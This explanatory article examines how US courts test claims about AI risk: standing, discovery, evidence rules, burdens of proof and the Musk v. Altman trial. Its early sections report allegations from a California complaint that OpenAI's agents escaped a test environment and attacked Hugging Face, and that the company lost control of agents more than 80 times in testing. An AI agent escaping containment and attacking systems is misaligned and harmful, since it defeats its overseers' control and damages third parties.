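# How courts test claims about AI risk

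## What happens to a claim about AI risk when it reaches a court?

A court case about AI risk is a lawsuit or prosecution in which someone asks a judge or jury to act on the claim that an AI system, or AI in general, is dangerous. Most of these cases are in the United States, many of them in California, where several leading AI companies are based. A court settles a dispute between particular parties; it does not investigate a technology as a scientific panel or legislature might. A fact about AI matters in court only if it is relevant under the law governing the dispute.

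Claims about AI risk reach courts in several kinds of case. In injury suits, people or bereaved families seek money for harm they blame on an AI product. Other plaintiffs want to stop AI development itself. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The nonprofits want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying new models, Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. AI risk also comes up in disputes over corporate promises, even when it isn't the main issue. Elon Musk sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly betraying a promise to stay a nonprofit, but the dangers of AI kept coming up in the testimony (Ortutay and O'Brien,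 *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, 2026).

A company or a citizen may also challenge a government decision, arguing that officials regulated a danger too harshly or wrongly ignored it. Massachusetts made the second argument when it sued the federal environmental agency over greenhouse gases. In 2007 the Supreme Court let the state's case be heard, according to UMKC School of Law's *Constitutional Limitations on the Judicial Power*. Claims about AI risk can also come up in criminal trials. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* reports that a jury convicted the protester Wynd Kaufmyn over a blockade in which she chained the doors of OpenAI's headquarters. Gazetteer SF reported that her lawyer had planned to argue necessity, the defense that a person had to commit a crime to prevent a greater and imminent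 harm.

### Three kinds of claim

"AI is dangerous" can mean at least three things in a courtroom, and they call for different proof.

A plaintiff may claim that an AI system has already hurt someone. The event probably left records, and the parties argue about what caused it and who is responsible. California's attorney general begins with such a claim in a November 2026 suit against OpenAI, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The attorney general alleges that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got out of an OpenAI test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for roughly two and a half days.

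The claim may instead be that a system has a dangerous property, such as ignoring instructions, whether or not it has injured anyone yet. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Someone with access to the models and the company's logs could check both allegations today.

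A claim that a future system could cause a catastrophe is harder to test because neither the system nor the catastrophe exists for anyone to examine. The plaintiff has to reason from present systems or rely on experts' forecasts.

Lawyers mix these claims, and the two California complaints mix them in opposite ways. The nonprofits list break-ins by AI agents and then write, "This is just the beginning," using the incidents as evidence for the catastrophe. The attorney general dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and presents the Hugging Face attack as the foreseeable result of careless testing. The state also quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", but its central allegations do not depend on whether those employees are right.

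### One sentence from complaint to appeal

A plaintiff might claim in a complaint that "advanced AI could cause human extinction." The steps below follow the order of a civil case in federal court. California's courts use a similar order under their own rules.

| Stage | Who decides | The question about the extinction sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Nobody yet | What legal claim does the plaintiff attach it to? |
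| Motion to dismiss | Judge | Whose injury is this, and how imminent? Does any law offer a remedy? |
| Discovery | Judge, if the parties disagree | Do documents about it bear on a claim or defense? |
| Rulings on evidence | Judge | By what method did the witness reach it, and to which issue is it relevant? |
| Trial | Jury or judge | Has the plaintiff proved the facts that the claim requires? |
| Remedy | Judge for an injunction, usually a jury for damages | For what order is it a ground? |
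| Appeal | Appellate judges | Did the trial judge get the law right, and can the findings stand? |

The plaintiff, the party asking the court for something, starts the case by filing a complaint and having it delivered to the defendant. Rule 8 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which appears in the University of Iowa's *Title III. Pleadings and Motions (Rules 7-16)*, requires only that the complaint include a short statement of why the court has jurisdiction, a short statement of the claim and a demand for relief. The lawyer who signs it also certifies that evidence supports its factual claims, or likely will after further investigation. These requirements are easy to meet, and the allegations in a complaint are not evidence. The nonprofits' complaint contains a version of the extinction sentence, alleging that the companies put "intolerably high odds" on disasters that include "the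 deaths of literally every human being on the planet".

The defendant usually has 21 days to respond. In federal court, an answer must admit each allegation, deny it, or plead a lack of knowledge, and whatever the defendant fails to deny generally counts as admitted. This could be uncomfortable for an AI company. The nonprofits quote Altman as saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and a flat denial of the extinction sentence would seem inconsistent with that.

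Most defendants try to avoid getting that far by moving to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case on the complaint alone. One common ground is that the law provides no remedy for what the complaint describes. Thomson Reuters' *Rule 12(b)(6)'s "Failure to state a claim"* explains that the judge then assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they add up to a legal claim. The judge does not have to accept bare legal conclusions. Since two Supreme Court decisions in 2007 and 2009, the claim must also be "plausible". *Motions to Dismiss for Failure to State a Claim After Iqbal* (Cecil, Cort and colleagues, 2011) studied the effects of this change for the federal judiciary.

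Another ground for dismissal is standing, which requires a person who sues to have a real stake in the dispute. A federal plaintiff needs an actual or imminent injury, a link between that injury and the defendant's conduct, and some prospect that a ruling would help. A judge could therefore accept for the sake of argument that advanced AI could cause human extinction and still dismiss the case because the plaintiff has shown no imminent injury. The nonprofits, who are in a state court with its own standing rules, say they were harmed by having to divert resources from other planned work, Swenson reported. A judge who lets a case go ahead on standing has not found that AI threatens anybody.

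In discovery, which comes next, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath before trial, in sessions called depositions. Under Rule 26, as Florida Justice reproduces it, the material must be relevant to a claim or defense and "proportional to the needs of the case". A company's internal estimates of catastrophic risk would plausibly matter in a suit that accuses it of misleading the public about safety, but would hardly matter in a suit over an unpaid invoice. After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, in which the judge decides some or all of the case without a trial because the parties have no real dispute about the facts and the law clearly favors one of them.

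If there is a trial, the judge decides what the jury may hear. The rule against hearsay is one obstacle to admitting a statement that AI could cause extinction. Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*, defines hearsay as a statement that the speaker does not make while testifying at the current trial or hearing, and that a party offers to prove what the statement asserts. The companion rule, which Indiana University reprints, excludes hearsay unless a statute or another rule allows it. If a hundred scientists sign an open letter warning of extinction, and a plaintiff offers it to prove that AI could cause extinction, the letter is hearsay because the scientists are not in court to be cross-examined. It is not hearsay if the plaintiff offers it only to prove that a company's directors had received a warning, because that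 does not depend on whether the scientists were right. The definition also leaves out most of a party's own statements when its opponent offers them, which makes chief executives' remarks attractive to plaintiffs.

An expert who testifies in person avoids the hearsay problem, but the judge still asks how the witness reached the opinion and whether the method is reliable enough for a jury to hear. The judge also asks which disputed issue the opinion would help to settle, and a sound opinion can fail on this point. Musk, for example, did not have to prove that AI could cause extinction. When his lawyer told the court that "we all could die as a result of artificial intelligence", Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers steered the lawyer back to the issue on trial, TechRadar reported.

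At trial, the judge generally settles the law and the jury settles the facts. The jury usually decides whether the defendant is responsible for the harm and how much money is due, according to *Civil Cases*, the federal judiciary's own summary. Justia's *Trials in Civil Lawsuits* notes that the Constitution guarantees a jury in federal suits for more than $20 in damages, but that a plaintiff who wants an injunction usually has no such right. In a suit to stop AI development, a single judge could therefore decide the facts. Under Rule 39, in the University of Iowa's *Title VI. Trials (Rules 38-53)*, that judge may seat an advisory jury, whose verdict is a recommendation. Even when the parties have a right to a jury, the judge can take an issue away from it if no reasonable jury would have enough evidence to find for one side.

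In a civil case, the plaintiff normally has the burden of proof, which is the duty to persuade whoever decides the facts. The usual standard is a "preponderance of the evidence". The Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*, a model instruction for federal juries in California and other western states, defines this as "more probably true than not true". California's own instruction, in Justia's *CACI No. 200. Obligation to Prove* (2003), uses the same standard and contrasts it with criminal trials, where the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

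This standard is easy to misapply to a risk. "More likely than not" refers to how sure jurors must be of the fact the plaintiff has to prove, not how probable a disaster must be. The nonprofits cite an estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, of about a 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". If the jurors believed that number and the law required the plaintiff to prove that AI will turn out badly, the plaintiff would lose, since 25 percent is less than half. If the law required proof only that the companies are creating a serious risk, the same jurors could be nearly certain that a one-in-four chance qualifies, and the plaintiff would win. The same evidence could therefore lead to either result, depending on what the judge says the law requires the plaintiff to prove.

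A plaintiff who wins still needs a remedy, and the main ones are damages, a declaration of the parties' rights, and an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing a specific thing. Damages are no use against extinction because nobody would be left to collect them. A claim about extinction risk is therefore most useful to a plaintiff seeking an injunction, and the judge will want to know whether the order sought against that defendant would reduce the danger. According to U.S. Courts, a temporary restraining order lasts up to 14 days, a preliminary injunction can last until the end of a trial, and a permanent injunction follows a win. To get an order before trial, a plaintiff ordinarily has to show that waiting would cause irreparable harm, which is separate from having a good claim. The Associated Press (2025) reported that at a February 2025 hearing, Gonzalez Rogers called Musk's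 argument on irreparable harm a "stretch" but declined to keep the case from going to trial.

If the losing side appeals, appellate judges work from the trial record instead of holding a second trial. They decide legal questions afresh but leave a trial judge's findings of fact alone unless these are "clearly erroneous", partly because the trial judge watched the witnesses testify. If a trial judge ever found, on evidence, that advanced AI could cause human extinction, the finding would be hard to overturn.

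### Deciding no more than the case requires

It may be a long time before a federal court makes a finding on whether AI endangers humanity, because nobody can simply ask it to. In 1793, while England and France were at war, President George Washington asked the Supreme Court what the country's treaties required of the United States. Chief Justice John Jay declined to answer. According to UMKC School of Law, his reason was that the Constitution lets federal courts interpret the law only in a real case or controversy, so they cannot give advisory opinions. Many state supreme courts can and do give them.

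In a real case, many judges also try to say as little as they can. *The minimalist*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as arguing that if a court can dispose of a case without deciding more, "it is necessary not to decide more". The great majority of civil cases never reach trial. Many settle, and the terms and some of the evidence may then stay private.

Even a full trial can be decided on grounds unrelated to AI. Musk's case ended on the statute of limitations, the deadline for bringing a suit, which is one of the defenses listed in Rule 8. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that after three weeks of testimony, the advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict. The jurors did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026), so they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its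 founding purpose, let alone whether its technology is dangerous.

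## Can anyone sue over a harm that has not happened yet?

The rule against advisory opinions also limits who may sue. A federal judge will not decide whether AI is dangerous just because a plaintiff is worried about it, even if the worry is well informed. Justice Antonin Scalia summarized standing as a question to the plaintiff, "What's it to you?", and Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeated it in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about an abortion drug.

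AI executives now warn about their own products, and Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* discusses whether anyone could sue to prevent a disaster. The lawyers in the article were doubtful, with good reason in federal court, but courts have not always rejected claims over future harm. One appeals court held that a 1 in 200,000 chance of skin cancer was enough to sue.

### Injury, causation and redress

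The standard statement of the test comes from the Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). Federal agencies must consult the government's wildlife officials before funding a project that might wipe out a protected species, but the Interior Department had decided this duty did not cover projects in foreign countries. Wildlife groups sued. Two of their members swore they had traveled abroad to study endangered animals and intended to return, but they had no definite plans. The Court assumed the projects threatened the animals but still rejected the suit, because neither member had shown an imminent injury of her own.

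The injury must be actual or imminent, concrete, and personal to the plaintiff, and it can't be the work of an independent third party. It must also be likely, not just conceivable, that a ruling would help. General allegations may be enough in a complaint, but by summary judgment the plaintiff needs specific evidence. A suit over AI risk could therefore survive a motion to dismiss on a claim about probability that the plaintiff can't yet support, then fail at summary judgment for lack of evidence.

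Congress can't waive the requirement that a plaintiff have a concrete injury. The Endangered Species Act allowed any citizen to sue, but the Supreme Court held in Lujan that people without a concrete injury still could not. A federal law letting anyone sue an AI developer would have the same limit.

The test also favors regulated companies. A company almost always has standing to challenge a regulation that applies to it. Someone who thinks the government regulates the company too little will find standing "substantially more difficult" to establish, a phrase the Court has used since Lujan. An AI company could sue over an order to test its model before release, while a person who fears the untested model might lack standing.

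### How likely, and how soon?

The strictest version of the imminence test comes from Clapper v. Amnesty International, a 2013 surveillance case that *Standing Still* (Chin, 2015) examines. Lawyers, human rights groups and media organizations feared that the government would use a 2008 law to intercept their conversations with people abroad. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that they lacked standing because the injury was not "certainly impending".

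Justice Samuel Alito broke the harm they feared into five steps. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts, choose to use this law rather than another, persuade a special court to approve its procedures, succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications, and catch a conversation that included one of the plaintiffs. Alito put no numbers on the steps, but such a list hurts a plaintiff because every step has to happen. If each step had an 80 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 33 percent. A judge could write a similar list for an AI catastrophe: a company builds a much more capable model, the model pursues a harmful goal, the safeguards fail, and nobody stops it in time.

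The dissenters thought Alito had made a likely event look unlikely by splitting it into separate steps. Justice Stephen Breyer argued that the government would probably intercept some of these calls if it was simply doing its job. "Certainty is not, and never has been, the touchstone of standing," he wrote. The majority conceded in a footnote that the Court had sometimes found standing based on a "substantial risk" of harm. Chin argues that because of this footnote, Clapper changed less than environmental lawyers feared.

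A year later the Court unanimously let an anti-abortion group, Susan B. Anthony List, challenge an Ohio law against false campaign statements before anyone had prosecuted it. The justices accepted either a "certainly impending" injury or a "substantial risk" of one. They have never said what percentage is substantial. Which standard a court applies could decide an AI case. Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" falls far short of showing that disaster is certainly impending, but most people would call a risk that large substantial.

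Even so, the plaintiff would have trouble showing that the harm is imminent. In the abortion drug case, the Supreme Court described an imminent injury as one "likely to occur soon", and Amodei's estimate has no date. A plaintiff who fears a remote disaster without good evidence has an even weaker case, and the people who sued over a particle collider failed for that reason.

Whether a plaintiff can sue also depends on the remedy. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the Supreme Court explained that a risk of future harm can support an injunction if it is imminent and substantial enough, but a plaintiff who wants damages needs an injury that has already happened. A credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals, and had sent the misleading reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The Court held that the other 6,332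 could not collect damages merely because the bureau might have sent their reports out as well. Exposure to a risk might support damages if it caused a separate harm.

Spending money on precautions usually doesn't count as that separate harm. The plaintiffs in Clapper had paid for flights so that they could talk to clients in person, and Alito replied that people cannot "manufacture standing" by harming themselves over a hypothetical danger. A person who builds a bunker because of AI could not sue for its cost unless the danger was already serious enough to give them standing.

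### Harm that passes through other people

The plaintiffs in the abortion drug case were doctors and medical associations who neither prescribed nor used mifepristone. They argued that looser federal rules would lead to more complications, that some of the patients would come to their emergency rooms, and that the doctors would then lose time and money or have to act against their consciences. All nine justices rejected this argument. Justice Kavanaugh distinguished speculative links, where nobody can predict how other people will react, from attenuated ones, where the effect may be predictable but is too far removed from its cause. For example, an emergency room doctor can't sue over a higher speed limit, even if it will predictably bring in more crash victims.

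The associations also said that they had spent money on studying the drug and warning the public instead of on other work. The Supreme Court answered that an organization cannot "spend its way into standing". The nonprofits suing the AI companies in San Francisco similarly say they were injured because they had to divert resources. In federal court, that theory would probably fail unless they could show that the companies had directly interfered with their services. They also could not rely on the argument that somebody must be able to sue. The Court calls this the "if not us, who?" argument and has long rejected it because, in its view, some questions belong to Congress and the voters.

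A suit against an AI developer has one advantage over the doctors' suit, because the developer built what the plaintiff fears. But the causal chain gets longer if the feared disaster requires a terrorist to misuse the model. A court order against one company also might not help if its rivals carry on, which is a problem for redress as well as causation.

A plaintiff can sometimes sue even when the harm depends on what other people do. In Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge federal approval of California's vehicle emission rules, although the rules applied to carmakers. The Court accepted that without the rules, carmakers would likely sell more cars that burn gasoline. The fuel producers could support that prediction with ordinary market behavior, while someone suing over rogue AI has much less evidence to draw on.

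### When plaintiffs bring numbers

The most detailed arguments about probability come from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agency rules. In the court's 2006 case *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the environmental group NRDC objected that the agency had allowed too much methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. NRDC's expert calculated that the permitted 16.8 million pounds would cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts.

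The D.C. Circuit first dismissed NRDC's case because the annual risk to any one member was trivial. The agency's own expert, who had built the model both sides were using, then told the judges that lifetime risk was the better measure. By that measure, a person's chance of getting nonfatal skin cancer from the rule was between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 129,000. Although the pesticide was no more dangerous than before, the judges changed their minds and found standing, noting that two to four of NRDC's nearly half a million members would develop cancer. NRDC then lost on the merits, and the court declined to say whether courts should use numbers like these at all.

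Less than a year later, a D.C. Circuit panel that included one of the NRDC judges was much more hostile to this kind of claim. In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), a consumer group with 130,000 members argued that a rule on tire pressure warnings was too weak and that several hundred more people a year would be hurt in crashes as a result. Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, wrote that combining 130,000 remote claims did not make any of them less remote. Almost every regulation leaves somebody at slightly more risk than a stricter one would, so a loose test would let almost anyone challenge almost any regulation.

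Kavanaugh pointed out that crash victims could sue after the crash. That is a fair answer about tires and a poor one about extinction.

Earlier decisions bound the panel, so it did not rule out risk as an injury. It required plaintiffs to show that the rule substantially increased their risk of harm and that the resulting probability of harm was substantial. Without the second condition, a plaintiff could sue over a rule that doubled a one-in-a-billion risk by calling the increase substantial. The judges gave no threshold but promised to be "very strict", and they asked Public Citizen for better evidence.

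In the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008), the group returned with a statistician's analysis and claimed that one part of the tire-pressure rule raised each member's lifetime risk of death by between 1.2 and 8.3 in 100,000. This was a higher risk of a worse injury than NRDC had claimed, but the court dismissed the case because it found the calculation unreliable. The statistician had included recalled tires, which tend to fail because of defects rather than low pressure. He had also counted the cars in which Public Citizen's preferred standard would give an earlier warning but ignored the 39 percent in which the warning would come later.

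Sturkie and Logan, in *Further Developments in the D.C. Circuit's Article III Standing Analysis*, collect several other figures from the same period.

| Claimed risk | Source of the danger | Enough for standing? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 21 million, nonfatal skin cancer | Methyl bromide, first opinion | No, too small |
| 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 129,000 over a lifetime, nonfatal skin cancer | Methyl bromide, second opinion | Yes |
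| 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 12,000 over a lifetime, death | Tire pressure rule | No, unreliable numbers |
| 1 in 10,000 a year, wildfire | Drilling below a nature preserve | Yes, in a trial court |
| 0.7 to 8.9 percent, spread of genetically engineered grass | Test plot | Yes, in a trial court |

In the 2008 case, Judge David Sentelle wanted the court to stop weighing probabilities. He wrote that if it continued, its judges would end up "looking more and more like legislatures rather than courts". The other two judges said they would have agreed if they had been free to follow the Supreme Court's precedents alone.

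The Supreme Court moved in Sentelle's direction the next year in *Summers et al. v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), a case about a rule that let the Forest Service sell timber from small sites without public comment. One member of the plaintiff groups planned to visit many national forests but couldn't name a threatened site on the itinerary. The forests cover more than 190 million acres, and Scalia wrote that there was "a chance, but … hardly a likelihood" that the visitor would reach an affected parcel. The four dissenters would have accepted a realistic threat that some members would be harmed. Scalia answered that relying on the "statistical probability" of harm to unnamed members would "make a mockery of our prior cases" (ABA Journal, *Scalia Rejects Standing Based on Affidavit of Frequent Forest Visitor*).

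One can argue that NRDC's case survives Summers, which did not mention skin cancer. The forest visitor in Summers could have named a specific forest, whereas nobody can say in advance which person will get a tumor from a thinner ozone layer.

### 500,000 people and a 1 percent chance

Suppose that there is a 1 percent chance each year of a severe AI incident: AI agents attack hospital computers, and 100,000 of the roughly 340 million people in the United States suffer physical injuries as a result. The victims are random. A group with 500,000 members sues a developer for an injunction. (These numbers are invented.)

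A member's risk is 0.01 × 100,000 / 340,000,000, or 1 in 340,000 a year. Over 50 years, that is about 1 in 6,800, or 19 times the higher estimate in NRDC's case. The attacks would injure about 1.5 members a year on average. If NRDC had standing, it seems this group should too.

But the average is misleading. Skin cancers strike people more or less independently, so with two to four cases expected among NRDC's members, the chance that at least one member would get cancer was around 90 percent or higher. In the AI example, nobody in the group gets hurt in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year about 147 people do. The chance that any member gets hurt this year is 1 percent. It would still be 1 percent if the group had five million members. **A large membership can turn many small, separate risks into a near certainty, but it can't do that for a single event that either happens or doesn't.**

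The group would fail the "certainly impending" test. It would have a better argument under the "substantial risk" test, since the chance of at least one incident in 50 years is just under 40 percent, but a judge could reasonably say that 50 years is not soon. Summers would be a serious obstacle because the group can't name the members who will be in a hospital where an incident occurs. TransUnion would at least allow the kind of remedy the group wants.

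Under the Public Citizen test, the group would have to isolate the risk that this developer adds. If rivals carried on, an injunction might lower the yearly chance only from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. Each member's lifetime risk would then fall by about 1 in 68,000. That reduction is still more than NRDC had to show, but a strict judge could easily call it insubstantial.

The suit depends on the judge accepting the 1 percent estimate, and it would probably fail on that point. Public Citizen had years of data on tire failures and lost because of how its statistician handled the data. There is no comparable record of severe AI incidents. An opposing expert could estimate 0.01 percent, and the judge would have little basis for choosing between the two figures.

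If the incident killed everyone instead, each member's risk would rise to the full 1 percent a year, 3,400 times what it was. The group could name any member as a future victim, so it would need only one plaintiff, not 500,000 members. The risk would also fall within the range that was enough in the case about genetically engineered grass. If a court accepted the probability, standing would be easier to establish for extinction than for an attack on hospitals.

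### Is a harm to everyone anybody's injury?

A harm can be a personal injury even if everyone suffers it. Courts often turn away "generalized grievances" that the plaintiff shares with the whole public, but that rule is mainly about abstract complaints, such as wanting the government to obey the law. Scalia, who took a narrow view of standing, illustrated the difference with a disaster in which many people suffer burns: even if two victims both burn an arm, "they are different arms". In 2007, the D.C. Circuit relied on this to hold that injuries from car crashes are personal no matter how many people suffer them. By the same reasoning, being killed along with the rest of humanity is a personal injury, but a plaintiff would have difficulty proving that it is imminent.

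Massachusetts v. EPA (2007) is the best precedent for a plaintiff suing over a future harm. Massachusetts wanted the federal government to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency replied that climate change affects everyone and that American cars were a small part of the problem. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a widely shared injury can still be grounds to sue and that a ruling need only reduce the danger, not remove it. "The risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real," Justice John Paul Stevens wrote. Chief Justice John Roberts objected in dissent that a remedy for the world's atmosphere would help Massachusetts no more than anyone else.

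That decision is hard to apply to AI. The plaintiff was a state, and Stevens said that states deserve "special solicitude" when a court considers standing. Congress had also given the state a right to challenge the agency's refusal to act, which relaxed the usual requirement to show that a court could remedy the harm. Most importantly, Massachusetts owned coastal land, and the sea was already rising over it. The state's standing rested mainly on that existing loss, and the possible catastrophe was secondary.

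People suing over AI risk could rely on its more immediate effects, as the opponents of two nuclear plants did in the 1978 Duke Power case. A company that AI agents have already hacked has a concrete injury and could sue for damages. To get an injunction, it would also need evidence that the agents were likely to hack it again. In a case that Scalia cited in Summers, a man whom police had put in a chokehold could not get an order against chokeholds because he couldn't show that police were likely to choke him again.

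### State courts can use a different test

These limits come from Article III of the federal Constitution, which does not bind state courts. States vary in how closely they follow the federal test. California's constitution has no equivalent clause, which helps explain why a suit to stop AI development would start in a San Francisco state court. However, a private plaintiff suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property.

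A defendant can sometimes move a case from state to federal court, for example if the case raises a question of federal law. Arguing there that the plaintiff lacks standing can backfire, because a federal judge who agrees normally has to send the case back to state court rather than dismiss it.

The Supreme Court can sometimes review a state case even when the plaintiffs lacked federal standing. In ASARCO v. Kadish (1989), Arizona taxpayers and teachers who could not have sued in federal court won a state court ruling against mining leases. The Supreme Court reviewed the ruling because it had injured the mining companies. If a state court ordered an AI company to stop training a model, the company could likewise ask the Supreme Court to hear any federal objection it had to the order.

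## What can a lawsuit force AI companies to reveal?

A plaintiff whose case survives a motion to dismiss can use discovery to make an AI company hand over records it never meant to publish. Journalists and safety researchers have no such power, because freedom of information laws cover government agencies, not private companies. But discovery covers only records relevant to the lawsuit, and the public may never see what the plaintiff finds.

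### Documents, depositions and subpoenas

Lawyers gather most of this evidence without involving a judge. In federal court, either side can send the other a written request for documents, and the recipient normally has 30 days to agree or object. Each side can also send written questions that the other must answer under oath, and can question witnesses in depositions, which normally last at most seven hours each. To get evidence from somebody outside the case, a lawyer can sign and serve a subpoena, a legal command to testify or produce documents, without asking a judge first.

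A party can also demand testimony from a company as a whole. The company then has to choose a witness and prepare that person to speak for it. OpenAI chose Vincent Monaco in a group of copyright cases in New York. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in those cases, found that Monaco "was not sufficiently or properly prepared" and that a pattern of objections had frustrated the questioning, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). OpenAI had to put Monaco forward a second time.

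When the parties disagree about whether a request is proportional, the judge weighs its burden against its likely benefit. The judge also considers how important the issues are, how much money is at stake, and which side has better access to the information. This last factor helps people who sue AI companies, because the companies hold nearly all the test results and logs. A court would probably reject a request for every document about AI risk as too broad but allow one for the safety tests of the model that allegedly hurt the plaintiff.

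Privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, and giving a lawyer a copy of an ordinary document does not make it privileged. Elon Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made this point in the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, taken in October 2025 for Musk's suit against OpenAI. Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, had written a memo criticizing its president, Greg Brockman. Sutskever's lawyer wouldn't let him say what he had learned from his lawyers about who else had copies of the memo.

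Tests that a company runs after someone sues are harder to get. The copyright plaintiffs asked Wang to make OpenAI produce certain evaluations from after the suits began, or at least list them as privileged. She refused, but left them free to ask again. An AI company could try to keep safety tests secret by having its lawyers commission them. A judge would then have to decide whether the company ran the tests because of litigation or would have run them anyway.

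If a party refuses to produce something, the judge can order it to. If it disobeys, the judge may make it pay the other side's costs, bar it from using certain evidence, or treat a disputed fact as proved. The rule is less strict about lost electronic data. The judge must find that a company meant to keep the data from the other side before telling jurors to assume that the data would have hurt the company.

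### When a company's words count against it

The federal rules let a plaintiff use a company's official statements against it at trial, along with anything its employees said about their work while they worked there. If the hearsay rule covered these statements, much of what discovery produces would be useless at trial. They are exempt because a company has no need to cross-examine itself and can call a witness to explain what it meant. The statement doesn't have to be a confession, and the speaker doesn't need firsthand knowledge.

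The exception covers a lot of what AI companies publish about risk. A plaintiff could use a system card, which describes a model's tests and dangers and is published at release, or a safety framework, which sets out when the company will hold a model back. The exception also covers the list of risks in a securities filing and a chief executive's public warnings. A frank system card therefore gives future plaintiffs more evidence than a vague one.

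The exception applies only when a statement is offered against the party that made it. A plaintiff could use Dario Amodei's 25 percent estimate against Anthropic, but would need another legal basis to use it against Google. OpenAI also can't use this exception to offer its own system card as proof that a model is safe. The statement must also be relevant, and a 2015 warning about AI in general proves little about a defect in a particular product.

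Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled on such statements before Musk's trial. Her *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) excluded testimony that quoted a Wall Street Journal article about Altman's firing, because no trial witness had written the article. She allowed questions about an Economist article on AI regulation because the witnesses answering them, former OpenAI directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had written it.

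She also kept out a former OpenAI executive's social media posts about leaving the company. She called the posts hearsay and rejected Musk's argument that they helped show he had sued on time. Her order doesn't discuss when the executive stopped working there, but timing can matter a great deal. **If a safety researcher writes in the company chat that a launch was reckless, a plaintiff can probably use the message against the company. If the researcher posts the same sentence after resigning, it is ordinary hearsay.**

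California's state courts, where the four nonprofits are suing, have a narrower rule. A statement generally counts against a company only if the speaker had authority to speak for it on that subject. A chief executive's warning would probably count, but an engineer's message might not.

### What came out in Musk v. Altman

Musk's suit produced the largest public collection of OpenAI's internal records, but most are about who controlled the company. The few about how it handled safety mainly concern its deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed new models before release.

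Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most direct evidence. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the board's review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether Altman was telling the truth. Her account is firsthand evidence that Altman misrepresented a safety procedure, but not that the model was dangerous. Murati described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related".

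Sutskever had described what seems to be the same episode in a 52-page memo to OpenAI's independent directors in 2023. He accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. Under questioning, he said his material on the safety board came from Murati and that he had never spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported. He didn't know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said of Altman's position on the matter. Anyone who read only the memo would have thought the episode had two witnesses instead of one.

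A different breach of procedure came up at trial. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for artificial general intelligence, testified that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Campbell didn't think this model posed a huge risk but worried about the precedent for more powerful ones. She also conceded that OpenAI's approach to safety was, in her "speculative opinion", better than that of Musk's company xAI.

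The former directors' testimony is evidence about governance, but it also bears on safety, because directors who don't know about a launch can't ask whether the product is ready. Robertson and Lopatto report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* that Toner learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley said the board could not trust the information it received.

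Other records had little to do with safety practice. The early emails in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* are mostly about the founders' plans and who would shape the organization. Fortune (2026) reported that during Altman's brief removal in 2023, he asked Murati whether things were going well or badly, and she texted back, "Sam this is very bad". Sutskever also described a proposal, made that weekend, to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, which he opposed.

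The lawyers had little reason to investigate the models. Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, so his side used Murati, Sutskever and Toner mainly to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). A suit over an injury caused by GPT-4 would have called for different documents, such as test results and records of why OpenAI approved the launch.

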